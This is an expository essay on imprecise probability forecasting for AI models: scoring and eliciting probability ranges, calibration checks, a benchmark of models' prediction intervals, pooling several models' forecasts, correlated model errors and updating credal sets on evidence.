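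The proof for one event starts with the range 0.3 to 0.6 and moves one bound at a time. The lower bound falls to 0.2, the upper bound rises to 0.7, the lower bound returns to 0.3, and the upper bound returns to 0.6. The score a range would get if the merger closes changes continuously along this route and ends where it began, so two different ranges on the route must get the same score. If the merger doesn't close, one of these two ranges scores at least as well as the other. That range therefore scores at least as well in both outcomes, so a forecaster who holds the other one loses nothing by misreporting.

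This argument does not apply to point probabilities, because they lie on a line. A path from 0.3 to 0.6 and back passes through the same forecasts twice, so no two different forecasts have to tie.

Dropping continuity, which looks like the weakest assumption, doesn't help much, because Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that a score satisfying the other conditions would have to be discontinuous almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either.

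Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, reach a similar result without assuming continuity. They call a score proper if the honest report has at least as good an expected score as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's credal set. A forecaster with a vacuous opinion considers every distribution possible, including one that makes the merger certain and one that makes it impossible. A proper score must therefore give the vacuous range at least as good a result as any other report in both outcomes. But for a forecaster whose probability is exactly 0.45, it must also give 0.45 at least as good an expected score as the vacuous range. This is possible only if the two reports tie in both outcomes. The same reasoning applies to every other range, so a proper score gives all reports the same result.

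### Accuracy and evidence

The theorem is a problem for philosophers such as Jim Joyce, who holds that accuracy is what makes opinions rational and that thin evidence calls for imprecise opinions. According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Joyce responds by denying that a single number can measure the accuracy of an imprecise opinion. If the merger closes, an opinion of 0.3 to 0.6 might have a range of Brier scores, from 0.16 to 0.49. Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb instead take the theorem as a further reason to reject imprecise opinions.

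Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would give up strict propriety. They think rational people need only find their own opinions acceptable, even if they find some other opinions acceptable too. Many scores satisfy this weaker condition. But under some further assumptions, such as that adding less accurate probabilities to a range never improves its score, every such score gives a range the same result as one point inside it. If a score uses the midpoint, for example, the range from 0.3 to 0.6 always scores the same as 0.45, and the vacuous range the same as 0.5.

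This result draws on earlier work by the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, who argued that accuracy alone never gives a reason to prefer an imprecise opinion to a precise one. Urbaniak replies that this holds only for a narrow set of questions. Someone who gives each of many events a probability of 0.5 also expects half of them to happen, and may do badly on questions about that frequency. Urbaniak describes cases in which the precise forecaster is less accurate than the imprecise one when such questions are included. This objection is weaker against precise forecasters who spread their belief over many possible frequencies.

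Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept Schoenfield's conclusion but deny that it undermines imprecise opinions. They argue that the reason for a range is the quality of the evidence, which can differ between two people even if 0.5 is equally accurate for both. This means an overseer cannot conclude from a good accuracy score that a range has the right width.

### Penalising missed opportunities

Jason Konek instead proposes scoring the bets that an opinion supports. *IP Scoring Rules*, a set of teaching slides from SIPTA, the main society for research on imprecise probability, distinguishes two kinds of error. Suppose a forecaster holds the range 0.3 to 0.6, a ticket pays 1 if the merger closes, and the merger does close. The forecaster was willing to sell the ticket for 0.7, which loses 0.3. This is a type 1 error. The forecaster was unwilling to buy the ticket for 0.5, which would have gained 0.5.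 This is a type 2 error.

The vacuous opinion never leads to a losing bet, but it misses every bet that carries any risk. A score that penalises both losing bets and missed bets therefore doesn't automatically favour it. However, somebody has to decide how much each kind of error matters, and different weights favour different opinions.

Konek (2023) wants every coherent opinion to have some score of this type under which no rival beats it in all outcomes, but doesn't claim that one such score can make everyone honest. Konek also reports a result by Van Camp on the limits of simple versions. If the penalty for a bet meets three conditions, it can depend only on what the bet pays in the outcome that occurs, and such scores protect only a restricted class of opinions from being beaten in all outcomes.

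### Two scores in strict order

No single-number score makes an honest imprecise forecast the uniquely best report. Seidenfeld and colleagues give a lexicographic score that does this for Γ-maximin forecasters, who judge each report by its worst expected score over their credal set. The score compares reports on one number first and uses a second number only to break ties.

Two altered Brier scores can elicit the lower and upper bounds of a credal set. The first applies to the lower bound and adds a penalty of 1 if the event doesn't happen. The worst case for a cautious forecaster is then the lowest probability in the set, so the best report is that probability. The second applies to the upper bound and adds 1 if the event does happen, which makes the highest probability the worst case and therefore the best report. A forecaster whose credal set runs from 0.3 to 0.6 reports 0.3 under the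 first score and 0.6 under the second.

The order of the two scores matters. If the overseer adds them together, the extra penalties cancel out and the forecaster reports 0.5 for both bounds. Giving the second score a small weight doesn't work either, because the lowest probability is then the worst case for the total and the forecaster reports 0.3 for both bounds. The method is therefore hard to use for training a language model, which usually needs a single reward.

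### Random weights

In Singh and colleagues' scheme, the decision-maker who uses the forecast collapses the reported range to a point, chooses the best action for that point and gives the forecaster a share of the result. If the forecaster knew in advance that the decision-maker would use the midpoint, reporting 0.45 would earn the same as reporting 0.3 to 0.6. More generally, Singh and colleagues prove that the score can't be strictly proper if the decision-maker announces beforehand the rule for choosing the point, provided that the rule respects unanimous preferences within the credal set.

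Their solution is to announce only the odds of using each rule. After the forecaster reports, the decision-maker draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and uses the point

λ × lower bound + (1 − λ) × upper bound.

The forecaster applies the same weight to the honest range when calculating the expected score. With a Brier score, the expected loss from misreporting is the squared difference between the reported point and the honest point, averaged over the weights. If every weight is equally likely, a forecaster who believes 0.3 to 0.6 loses 0.0075 by reporting 0.45 and about 0.043 by reporting 0 to 1. Only reporting 0.3 to 0.6 loses nothing, because the points match at every weight only if both bounds are right. In a simulation where the forecaster believed 0.4 to 0.6, this score was highest only when the forecaster reported exactly that range.

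The method depends on forecasters using the drawn weight to evaluate their own opinion. Someone who privately settles on 0.45 regardless of the weight would do best by reporting 0.45. The decision also needs enough options for different probabilities to lead to different actions. If the only options are to sign a contract or not, many ranges produce the same payment.

### Asking for every admissible forecast

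Another way to learn someone's credal set is to ask which point forecasts they would be willing to give. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, suppose that a forecaster will receive a strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, on one point forecast. They work out which forecasts are admissible under three decision rules.

Under a strictly proper score, each distribution has exactly one best forecast, the probability it assigns to the event. If a forecaster uses E-admissibility, their list of acceptable points is therefore exactly the set of probabilities they consider possible, even if that set has gaps. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give the example of a coin from a factory that makes only two types, one landing heads a quarter of the time and the other three-quarters. The list would contain only 0.25 and 0.75.

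Maximality permits the whole range of forecasts from 0.25 to 0.75, not only the endpoints. No rival beats 0.5 under both distributions, because a higher forecast does worse if the coin's chance is 0.25 and a lower one does worse if it is 0.75. The same reasoning applies to every other point between the two.

Gaps can matter when several events are involved. Suppose two experts agree that the regulator and the shareholders will decide independently. One expert puts the probabilities of approval at 0.4 and 0.2, respectively, and the other puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. An equal mixture of the two opinions gives each approval a probability of 0.5, but gives both together 0.28 instead of the 0.25 that independence requires. The mixture therefore makes the approvals dependent, though both experts consider them independent.

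This method doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it scores a point rather than the list. The score includes no penalty for leaving points off the list or adding others, so the overseer has to trust the forecaster to say honestly what they would accept.

### What a cautious forecaster reports

A Γ-maximin forecaster usually has only one acceptable point, and it may say little about the credal set. If the probability of the event is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is

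q² + p(1 − 2q).

When q is below 0.5, a higher p makes this score worse, so the worst case is the upper end of the credal set. When q is above 0.5, the worst case is the lower end. At exactly 0.5, the score is 0.25 whatever p is. These are the worst expected scores for two opinions:

| Report | Opinion 0.3 to 0.6 | Opinion 0.6 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2625 | 0.2825 |
| 0.50 | **0.2500** | 0.2500 |
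| 0.60 | 0.3000 | **0.2400** |
| 0.70 | 0.3700 | 0.2500 |

The forecaster reports 0.5 for the first opinion and 0.6 for the second. Schervish and colleagues prove that, in general, the forecaster reports 0.5 if the range contains it and otherwise the end of the range nearest to 0.5.

The special role of 0.5 comes from the Brier score, not from the evidence. Schervish and colleagues also describe a strictly proper score whose safe answer is about 0.58. Under that score, the same cautious forecaster reports about 0.58 for an event whose probability they put between 0.3 and 0.6.

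The wording of the questions can matter too. In an example adapted from Schervish and colleagues, a forecaster has no idea whether a merger will close by June, close between July and December, or not close this year. If the forecaster is asked for the probability of each outcome and scored on all three, the safe answer is 1/3 for each. But if the forecaster is asked only for the probability that the merger closes by June and the probability that it closes by December, the safe answer is 0.5 for both, which implies that it can't close between July and December.

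### Models trained on the Brier score

These results are about idealised forecasters, and nobody appears to have tested whether they apply to language models. In the simplest case, a model is trained to minimise its average Brier score on resolved questions. The average acts like a single distribution, so the model learns to state how often similar questions resolved "yes". Training never rewards it for distinguishing a well-supported 0.45 from a 0.45 given under great uncertainty, so it doesn't learn from this training how wide a range to give if the overseer later asks for one.

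A model might also become cautious, for example because another part of its training heavily penalizes large errors. It could then drift as close to 0.5 as its information allows. An answer of 0.5 would reveal little about the evidence, and an answer of 0.6 might be the bottom of a range from 0.6 to 0.8.

An overseer could check for an imprecise opinion by describing different strictly proper scores in the prompt. A forecaster with a precise opinion should give the same answer under all of them, but a cautious one whose opinion is the range 0.3 to 0.6 would move from 0.5 under the Brier score to 0.58 under another score. The test would need many repetitions, because Yamin and colleagues found that models sometimes change their probabilities without good reason when the prompt announces a penalty.

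Replacing a range with a cautious point can also mislead whoever uses the forecast, because the safest answer for the Brier score may not be a safe basis for a different decision. Suppose a cautious planner can buy a ticket on the merger for 0.4. With the range 0.3 to 0.6, the worst expected result is a loss of 0.1, so the planner declines. With the reported 0.5, the safest answer for the Brier score, the planner expects a gain of 0.1 and buys.

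### Calibration for ranges

Since no score can be relied on to make ranges honest, the overseer has to compare them with what happened. Ranges are calibrated if, among the events given the same range, the share that happened lies within it, allowing for chance. Suppose a model gave ranges for 200 questions that have now resolved:

| Range | Questions | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
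| 0.1 to 0.3 | 50 | 11 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 60 | 27 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 50 | 38 | 0.76 |

Three of the four shares lie within their ranges. The exception is the third row, where 34 of 40 events happened although the upper bound was 0.7. If each event had a probability of 0.7 and the events were independent, 34 or more would happen only about 2% of the time, so the model's upper bound was probably too low for these questions. Thirty out of 40 (0.75) would also be outside the range, but chance could easily explain it.

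Small samples make this test weak. If a model assigns a probability range of 0.3 to 0.6 to events that happen 70% of the time, the overseer needs about 100 resolved forecasts to have even a 50% chance of a clear result. The events also need to be reasonably independent, because forty mergers that all depended on the same court ruling would be closer to one observation than to forty.

An overall share within the forecast range can hide large errors. The 60 questions in the second row might consist of 30 technology mergers, of which 24 closed, and 30 bank mergers, of which three closed. The overall share is 0.45, but the shares for the two groups are 0.8 and 0.1, both far outside the range of 0.3 to 0.6. If that range was right for each merger, it should hold approximately for any large group that the overseer picks without looking at the outcomes. Ranges are therefore worth checking separately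 by subject and by deadline.

### Why width needs its own check

A model that answered "0 to 1" to all 200 questions would pass every calibration test, because any share lies between 0 and 1. Calibration can show that ranges are too narrow or in the wrong place, but not that they are too wide. The overseer should therefore also report the average width, which is 0.275 in the example, compared with 1 for the model that always answers "0 to 1".

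It also helps to score a point from each range. The midpoints in the example have an average Brier score of 0.206, while the vacuous forecaster's midpoint of 0.5 always scores 0.25, so the ranges contained useful information about which events would happen. Midpoint scores don't measure how wide the ranges are.

If two models are equally well calibrated on the same questions, the one with narrower ranges is usually more useful. But an observed share of 0.45 does not by itself justify narrowing the wider ranges, because that share was unknown when the model made its forecasts and the next group of mergers may differ.

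A forecaster whose precise probabilities match the true frequencies also gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. Singh and colleagues report that Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) found that calibration and good scores can diverge for imprecise forecasts. Suppose the cautious forecaster's opinion about a group of mergers is 0.3 to 0.6, and 35% of them close. The opinion is calibrated, but the safest report under the Brier score is 0.5, which is too high. Fröhlich and Williamson studied users who plan for the worst case, using a score that is proper but not strictly proper. An overseer should therefore keep calibration results separate from scores.

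### Prediction intervals in QuantSightBench

Language models have a clearer record on prediction intervals, which are ranges for unknown quantities. These are easier to score than ranges of probabilities because a forecaster with a single precise distribution has one correct 90% interval, which leaves 5% of the probability outside it on each side. The usual score for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If a model's 90% interval for a share price is 40 to 52 dollars and the actual price is 55, the score is 12 + 20 × 3 = 72.

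This score rewards honest forecasts. Raising the upper end by one dollar always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by about 20 whenever the price is above the interval. Raising it therefore improves the expected score until the probability of a price above the interval falls to 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about quantities, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a 90% interval. A calibrated model's intervals would have contained about 900 of the 1,000 true values.

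No model reached the 90% target. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance would move a calibrated model's result by only a percentage point or two, so these shortfalls reflect overconfidence. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and models released since the study may come closer to 90%.

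Coverage was worst for large numbers. Most models covered more than 80% of the true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Coverage also fell from about 86% when a model searched once to 65% when it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because models search more on harder questions, not because searching lowers coverage.

All the models tended to give wider intervals when their central estimates were less accurate. But wide intervals did not guarantee good coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were fairly wide, yet they contained only 68.0% of the true values.

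Coverage also depended on the prompt. When the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. An overseer who wants a 90% interval should therefore ask for one explicitly. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6%, but GPT-5.1 did best at a medium reasoning setting.

Coverage has the same weakness as calibration for ranges. A model could reach exactly 90% by giving a very wide interval on nine questions out of ten and a very narrow one on the tenth. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also calculated the interval score, using the logarithms of the values so that questions about very large numbers didn't dominate the average. GPT-5.1's coverage was 74.6%, slightly below GPT-5.4's, but its interval score was better because its intervals were better placed.

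This is only indirect evidence about credal ranges. A model whose prediction interval is too narrow is overconfident about the quantity, but it can make that mistake while stating a single precise distribution. Models in the benchmark never had to give a lower and an upper probability, so the results don't show whether a range like 0.3 to 0.6 is too narrow.

The true value fell outside Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% intervals 20.9% of the time, which gives the overseer a reason for caution about extreme probabilities. If the upper end of a 90% interval for a share price is 52 dollars, the model implicitly gives a 5% probability to a price above 52. If the misses were split evenly between high and low values, events to which the model implicitly gave 5% happened about 10% of the time. The study doesn't report the split, so an overseer should check this on the relevant type of question before adjusting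 any forecasts.

### Rounding and imprecision

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found that rounding probabilities into a few broad categories, such as "unlikely" or "roughly even chance", consistently made forecasts less accurate. They used 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and categories that matched common verbal expressions, including ones recommended to intelligence analysts. Some people would use such categories to avoid the problem of scoring ranges, on the grounds that finer distinctions are arbitrary, but the finer distinctions in these forecasts contained real information.

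The loss depends on how far rounding moves the forecast. If the right probability is 0.45 and the forecaster rounds it to 0.5, the expected Brier score gets worse by 0.05², or 0.0025. With seven equal categories, the average loss is about 0.0017 if the original forecasts were right and evenly spread. That is about 1% of a Brier score of 0.17, and a larger share of a better forecaster's score. Rounding worsens a logarithmic score more when the probability is near 0 or 1.

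An imprecise forecast need not lose accuracy the way a rounded one can, because rounding replaces one precise number with another. Rounding both 0.45 and 0.54 to 0.5 erases the difference between them, while giving the ranges 0.40 to 0.50 and 0.49 to 0.59 preserves it. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) that declining to pick a number from a range need not lose information, because the range records that there isn't enough reason to pick one. A best guess that someone gives when forced may not be their actual opinion. DiGiovanni also argues that the track record of precise forecasts in areas such as geopolitics does not settle how precise people's opinions should be.

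That reply is right about what the experiment tested, but the result still matters for ranges. It shows that human forecasters' small adjustments were informative on average, including ones they might have struggled to justify. An overseer who replaces every forecast near 0.45 with a standard range from 0.3 to 0.6 would lose that information, as rounding would.

In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton suggests that the real disagreement is about how much precision is reasonable. Hardly anyone would take seriously a friend who put the chance of rain at 0.50496847, so almost everyone already accepts some limit on precision. The tournament data suggest that short-term geopolitical questions justify more precision than a handful of verbal categories can express. The data offer much less guidance on questions with few precedents, where nobody has thousands of resolved forecasts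 to test.

An overseer can record a model's best estimate to two decimal places alongside its lower and upper bounds. This takes almost no extra effort, and the overseer doesn't have to choose between a number and a range before seeing the evidence. When the questions resolve, the overseer can use the estimates to measure accuracy and the bounds to check calibration. If the estimates score no better than the same estimates rounded to the nearest 0.1, the overseer can drop the second decimal place.

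## Combining the forecasts of several models

Suppose an overseer asks three models for the probability of a merger. The first gives 0.3 to 0.6, the second gives 0.5 to 0.8, and the third gives exactly 0.55. The overseer could take the convex hull of the union, which includes every distribution that any model allows and all mixtures of them. This gives 0.3 to 0.8. The overseer could instead take the intersection, which includes only the distributions that every model allows, and get exactly 0.55. Averaging the lower bounds and averaging the upper bounds would give 0.45 to 0.65. If the third model gave 0.45 instead, the convex hull would stay the same, the intersection would be empty because the second model allows nothing below 0.5, and the averaged bounds would be about 0.42 and 0.62.

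| Rule | Third model gives 0.55 | Third model gives 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Hull of the union | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Intersection | 0.55 | Empty |
| Average of the bounds | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.62 |

*Combination of Upper and Lower Probabilities* treats the intersection as joining the sources with "and" and the hull as joining them with "or". The intersection makes sense if every model is right, since the probability must then lie in all three ranges. But a small error by one model can make the intersection far too narrow or even empty. Troffaes (2006) notes in *Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions* that the conjunction rule fails when experts conflict, and proposes modelling how far to trust each one.

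The hull contains the correct probability if at least one model is right, but a single bad model can make it too wide to be useful. *Opinion Pooling*, a 2024 survey by Elkin and Pettigrew, points out that one extreme expert can stretch the hull to something like 0.01 to 0.99, and the rule has no weights to limit that expert's influence.

Averaging the bounds suits models of similar quality whose errors partly cancel. Its weakness is that the resulting interval is only as wide as the models' intervals are on average, so disagreement between models does not widen it. If one model gives exactly 0.1 and another exactly 0.9, the result is exactly 0.5.

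### Unanimity, new evidence and independence

If all the models give an event the same probability, the combined forecast should too. Hulls and ordinary averages have this property, but some other rules, such as geometric pooling, don't. For two models, geometric pooling multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose both models give a probability of 1/2 that the merger will not close this year. One gives 1/6 to closing by June and 1/3 to closing later in the year, and the other swaps these two probabilities. Geometric pooling then gives a probability of about 0.51, rather than 1/2, that the merger will not close this year.

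The result should also not depend on whether the overseer combines the forecasts before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose two models give the merger probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, and the regulator then publishes a finding that is three times as likely if the merger will close as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the finding triples each model's odds, so the forecasts rise to 0.56 and 0.82, which average 0.69. If the overseer averages first, the finding raises the average from 0.45 to 0.71. The hull is 0.56 to 0.82 in either order.

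This holds for the hull only if every model sees the finding and gives it the same strength. If only the first model sees it, the forecasts become 0.56 and 0.60, and the hull looks very precise because one model is missing evidence. An overseer should therefore make sure all the models have the important documents before treating a narrow hull as agreement.

The third property is preserving independence. If two events are independent in every source's forecast, they arguably should be independent in the combined forecast too. A mixture can make them dependent, as with the two experts' forecasts about the regulator and the shareholders. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate the harm this can do with two forecasters, Bill and Sue, who both think that the toss of a biased coin is independent of the weather.

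| | Heads | Rain | Heads and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| Sue | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| Equal mixture | 0.425 | 0.55 | 0.2075 |

The hull contains the equal mixture, which gives heads and rain together 0.2075 instead of the 0.234 that independence requires. In general, a mixture with weight w on Bill differs from independence by

w(1 − w) × (Bill's heads − Sue's heads) × (Bill's rain − Sue's rain).

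The dependence therefore disappears only if the forecasters agree about one of the events or one forecaster gets all the weight. A group that uses the mixture for some combinations but multiplies probabilities for others is open to a Dutch book. Elkin and Pettigrew construct one that costs the group $52.50 for certain on bets that pay $1,000.

The dependence is reasonable if the mixture represents doubt about which forecaster is right. Rain would be evidence for Bill, who thought it more likely, and Bill gives heads a lower probability. But skill at forecasting weather is weak evidence of skill at forecasting coin tosses, so the dependence is probably a mistake here.

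An overseer can avoid it by keeping a list of the sources' own distributions without the mixtures. The list has all three properties:

| Rule | Keeps agreement about an event | Same result before or after shared evidence | Keeps shared independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Yes | No | No |
| Geometric pooling | Not always | Yes | No |
| Convex hull | Yes | Yes | No |
| List of distributions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

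The choice between the list and the hull can affect decisions. Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992) observe in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* that an option can be E-admissible for the hull but not for the list. Suppose two models give the merger probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and a planner can buy or sell a ticket for 0.5 that pays 1 if the merger happens, or take a guaranteed 0.1. Under each model's forecast, one of the trades has an expected gain of 0.3, so the guaranteed payment is not the best option. Under a mixture at 0.5 it is, because both trades have an expected gain of zero. Many planners would find the guaranteed payment sensible, which is a point in favour of the hull.

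### A range or a single average

Isaac Levi argued that people who disagree should begin by suspending judgement between their opinions. In *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry* (1985), he distinguishes the common ground from which an inquiry starts from the agreement that evidence may produce at its end. If one person gives the merger a probability of 0.3, another gives it 0.6 and both adopt 0.45, they have settled the question without learning anything about the merger. Levi would keep both opinions open, along with every weighted average of them, because any of these could prove to be the right resolution. But he does not think mere disagreement is enough reason to open one's mind, so an overseer need not widen a range for every model that dissents.

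In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana turn Levi's view into a pooling rule, the convex hull. Their best argument is that no standard rule for producing a single distribution has all of the properties that this rule has, which include the first two in the table.

Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, objects that the union can only grow as more experts join, so it reflects the least informative opinions, while the intersection can only shrink. With enough experts, one would expect some convergence towards an average. Nau also finds the theoretical reason for averaging bounds unclear. Nau instead has forecasters state how much of a limited stake they would risk at each bound. The overseer then works out how much a bettor with a given probability for the merger would expect to win from the forecasters. The less the bettor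 expects to win, the better that probability fits the forecasts.

Suppose the three models whose forecasts had no probability in common are given equal stakes, which each would risk in full at its stated bounds. A bettor who assigns a probability of 0.5 then expects to win about 3% of the total stake, compared with 24% for a bettor at 0.3 and 38% for one at 0.8. The combined opinion therefore centres on 0.5 despite the conflict. Giving a better-informed model a larger stake would increase its influence.

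Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that common ground shrinks as more people join, and that precision should come from evidence instead of pooling. Stewart and Nielsen (2018) show that evidence can narrow a set of opinions towards a single probability in at least some cases. But Stewart and Ojea Quintana also distinguish seeking common ground from using opinions as evidence. An overseer usually uses the models' forecasts as evidence, because the models don't have to agree on anything. The argument for the hull is therefore weaker for a group of models than for a committee that must act together.

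Elkin and Pettigrew give two accuracy arguments for a single weighted average. If the combined forecast is not a weighted average of the sources' forecasts, some other forecast has higher expected accuracy according to every source. For example, if two models forecast 0.3 and 0.6, then 0.6 has a better expected score than 0.7 under both forecasts. The arguments rule out any forecast that isn't a weighted average, but they don't determine which weighted average to choose.

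The second argument uses the identity that the Brier score of an equal-weight average equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. Forecasts of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 have an average Brier score of 0.3175 if the merger closes, and their variance is 0.015, so the combined forecast of 0.45 scores 0.3025. The improvement is the same if the merger fails. Averaging therefore beats picking a model at random whenever the models disagree, though it may do worse than the best model.

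Elkin and Pettigrew report a proof that if an overseer would adopt either model's forecast after seeing it alone, and the models might disagree, then updating by Bayes' rule can't always lead the overseer to adopt the average of the two forecasts. Averaging can also fail to use all the evidence. Suppose two models start at 0.5, and a different, independent piece of evidence moves each to 0.7. Together, the evidence supports about 0.84, but both the average and the hull stay at 0.7. If the models instead read the same article, 0.7 is right, so the overseer needs to know whether the models' evidence is independent.

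### Correlated errors between models

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

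The correlation between the models' errors overstates how much their reasoning has in common, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two models gave unrelated random answers between 0.4 and 0.6, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99. A better test would compare each model with a strong common benchmark, such as the Metaculus community's forecast, instead of the outcome.

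Spiro's finding about bias is more worrying. All three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 0.12, 0.07 and 0.14 on average. If a merger's true probability were 0.35, errors of that size would produce forecasts of 0.47, 0.42 and 0.49. The hull, 0.42 to 0.49, would be narrow but would exclude the true probability, and any average of the forecasts would also be too high.

Quiz questions give more direct evidence of shared mistakes because their answers don't depend on chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option much more often than they would by chance. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same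 wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

A narrow hull across models is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, and so is a narrow range from Yang and colleagues' credal prompt. An overseer can use the calibration check for ranges to test whether the models' hulls tend to be too narrow.

### Tests of combined forecasts

Averaging repeated forecasts from a single system already helps. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the mean, trimmed mean and median of ten forecasts all had much better Brier scores than one forecast chosen at random. The choice between these averages made little difference.

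Using different models can help more. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used 113 Metaculus questions to find the best way to divide five forecasts among five models. They tried all 101 combinations with no more than three forecasts from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

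Aitchison and colleagues then removed each model in turn and found the best combination without it. On a scale where always answering 0.5 scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points and removing the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was only third in individual accuracy, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. The combinations were chosen and scored on the same questions, and the paper gave no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the gains.

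Adding weak models can make a group worse than its best member. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often did not win the vote. Aitchison and colleagues' models were all about equally good, which probably helps explain why combining them worked better.

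Shared errors also limit the gain from combining models in other kinds of forecasting. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined an ensemble of epidemic models of COVID-19. The ensemble reduced the error of a baseline forecast by 34%, compared with 33% for its best member. If the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the reduction would have been about 97%.

Equal weights make most sense when the models are about equally good at the type of question. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) instead train each model to wager on its forecast and use the wagers as weights. Under their payment rule, a model's best wager is proportional to its own estimate of how much better it will score than the others. The method predicted about as well as centrally learned weights, but it needs resolved questions for training.

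If the questions are logically related, every model should answer all of them before the overseer averages the forecasts. As Kotawala notes, an average of coherent sets of forecasts is itself coherent, but the average may be incoherent if each model answers only some of the questions.

### When to average, keep the range or investigate

Averaging is the best default for routine forecasts when the models have similar records, their errors differ and the user needs one number. The overseer should choose models for their differences as well as their accuracy, and use resolved questions to check that the average beats the best single model. Running one model five times is easier, but averaging those runs can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

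The range is more useful when the models disagree for reasons nobody can yet weigh and the decision would change somewhere between their forecasts. Before taking the convex hull of the forecasts, the overseer should remove any model that misread the question, because the hull would give its answer as much influence as the others. If independence between events matters, it is better to also keep the separate distributions.

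When models disagree because of something the overseer can find out, the overseer should look into it. If one model gives the merger 0.6 because it found a settlement with the regulator and another gives 0.3 without mentioning one, the overseer should check the settlement and show it to both. Discussion between the models may also help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. Models were also less likely to simply follow one another when each started with different evidence. The overseer can use the new forecasts if they converge after the models see the settlement. But if they converge without any new evidence or argument, the original range of 0.3 to 0.6 is still the better record of their disagreement.

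## Updating a credal set on new evidence

The standard way to update a credal set on new evidence is to condition each of its distributions on that evidence by Bayes' rule and keep all the results.

Suppose a doctor puts the probability that a patient has an illness between 0.1 and 0.3, because clinics report different rates. A test detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, and the patient tests positive. If the rate is 0.1, then 100 of every 1,000 such patients are ill and 90 of them test positive, but so do 90 of the 900 healthy patients. A positive result therefore raises the probability of illness to 0.5. The same calculation from 0.3 gives 270 ill patients among 340 positive results, or 0.79.

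| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

The positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 9 at both ends of the range. The width of the range grows from 0.20 to 0.29 only because the same change in odds moves a probability furthest near the middle of the scale.

Conditioning changes the distributions but does not rank them. A positive result had probability 0.34 under the rate of 0.3 and 0.18 under the rate of 0.1, so someone who had given each rate a weight would now shift weight towards 0.3. A credal set has no weights, so both distributions stay in it and neither counts for more than the other. This makes the rule cautious, but it also causes the rule's two best-known problems.

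### Evidence that widens the range

The first problem is dilation, in which evidence widens a range at both ends. Take a fair coin and an unrelated claim whose probability, x, could be anything between 0 and 1. Before any evidence, the four possible combinations have these probabilities:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | x/2 | x/2 |
| Claim false | (1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)/2 |

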